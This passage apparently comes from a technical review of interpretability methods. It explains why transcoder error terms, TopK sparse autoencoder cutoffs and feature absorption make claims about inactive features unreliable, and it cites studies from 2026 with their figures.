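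To study a single prompt, researchers add an error term for whatever the transcoder misses, so that the replacement model matches the original exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the error terms are specific to that prompt, so the match holds only for it. This is a serious limitation for absence claims, which are about what would have happened if an inactive feature had been active.

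When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later were fairly similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The error terms can also hide the mechanism. When Claude refused an obfuscated request to write malware, almost everything in the graph above the obfuscated text was error, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

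Which features are at zero also depends on how researchers build the replacement. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders on two image-generating models with the same penalty for active features. In each model's image-processing part, the transcoders had 137 to 584 active features per token for FLUX.1[dev] and 867 to 2,986 for SD3.5-medium. Feature activations were about ten times smaller in SD3.5-medium, so the penalty suppressed them less.

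*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines TopK SAEs, which score every feature, keep the k highest positive scores and set all other features to zero. The public SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position. The two SAEs in the pair Li studied most leave 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance in the activations unexplained. A feature that scores just below the cutoff is set to exactly zero, and it can become active only because another feature's score falls.

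Across five public pairs of SAEs, setting one active feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Much of this switching comes from the SAE's rule, which makes a feature that crosses the cutoff jump between zero and a substantial weight even if its score has barely moved. In a typical case, the features that switched on or off implied a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the model's activation vector, and a change in the SAE's error cancelled the excess.

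ReLU SAEs avoid these jumps, since a feature's weight grows gradually from zero. In the one ReLU pair that Li tested, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change in weights. But this pair left more variance unexplained than the TopK pair for the same model and layers (17.4% and 21.7%, compared with 12.6% and 16.4%). The pairs came from different releases, so the activation function may not be the reason for the difference.

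Two SAEs for the same model can also differ in what they set to zero. Li trained several SAEs from different random starting weights and tried to rebuild the attribution graph of one from the features of another. Using all of the second SAE's features recovered 85% of the graph, measured by its squared size, while using only its active features recovered 47%. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff made up 73% of the difference. So some of the features that one SAE sets to zero represent information that another SAE represents with active features.

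A feature can be zero even when the concept it seems to represent is present. In feature absorption, specific features take over some of the cases that a general feature would otherwise cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Such a feature would be exactly zero on a text about New York, but that wouldn't show that the model had failed to recognise a US city.

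Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found a related problem in a toy model whose true concepts were known. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features that closely matched a concept's direction never fired when the concept was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. Ablating some of these features had no effect because they were already at zero, yet changing their weights by hand strongly and specifically affected the concept. Here too, a null ablation result doesn't show that a unit is irrelevant. The evidence from real models is thin, since Bal matched only 7 features in an SAE for GPT-2 small, one of which had the same problem.

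Unlike transcoder features, MLP neurons are part of the model itself, so they introduce no reconstruction error, but their activations are rarely zero. Ameisen and colleagues note that their graphs can use MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. With either, a researcher who claims that a unit's inactivity caused the output still has to test this in the original model, by raising the unit to a value it takes on a comparable prompt and checking whether the output changes.
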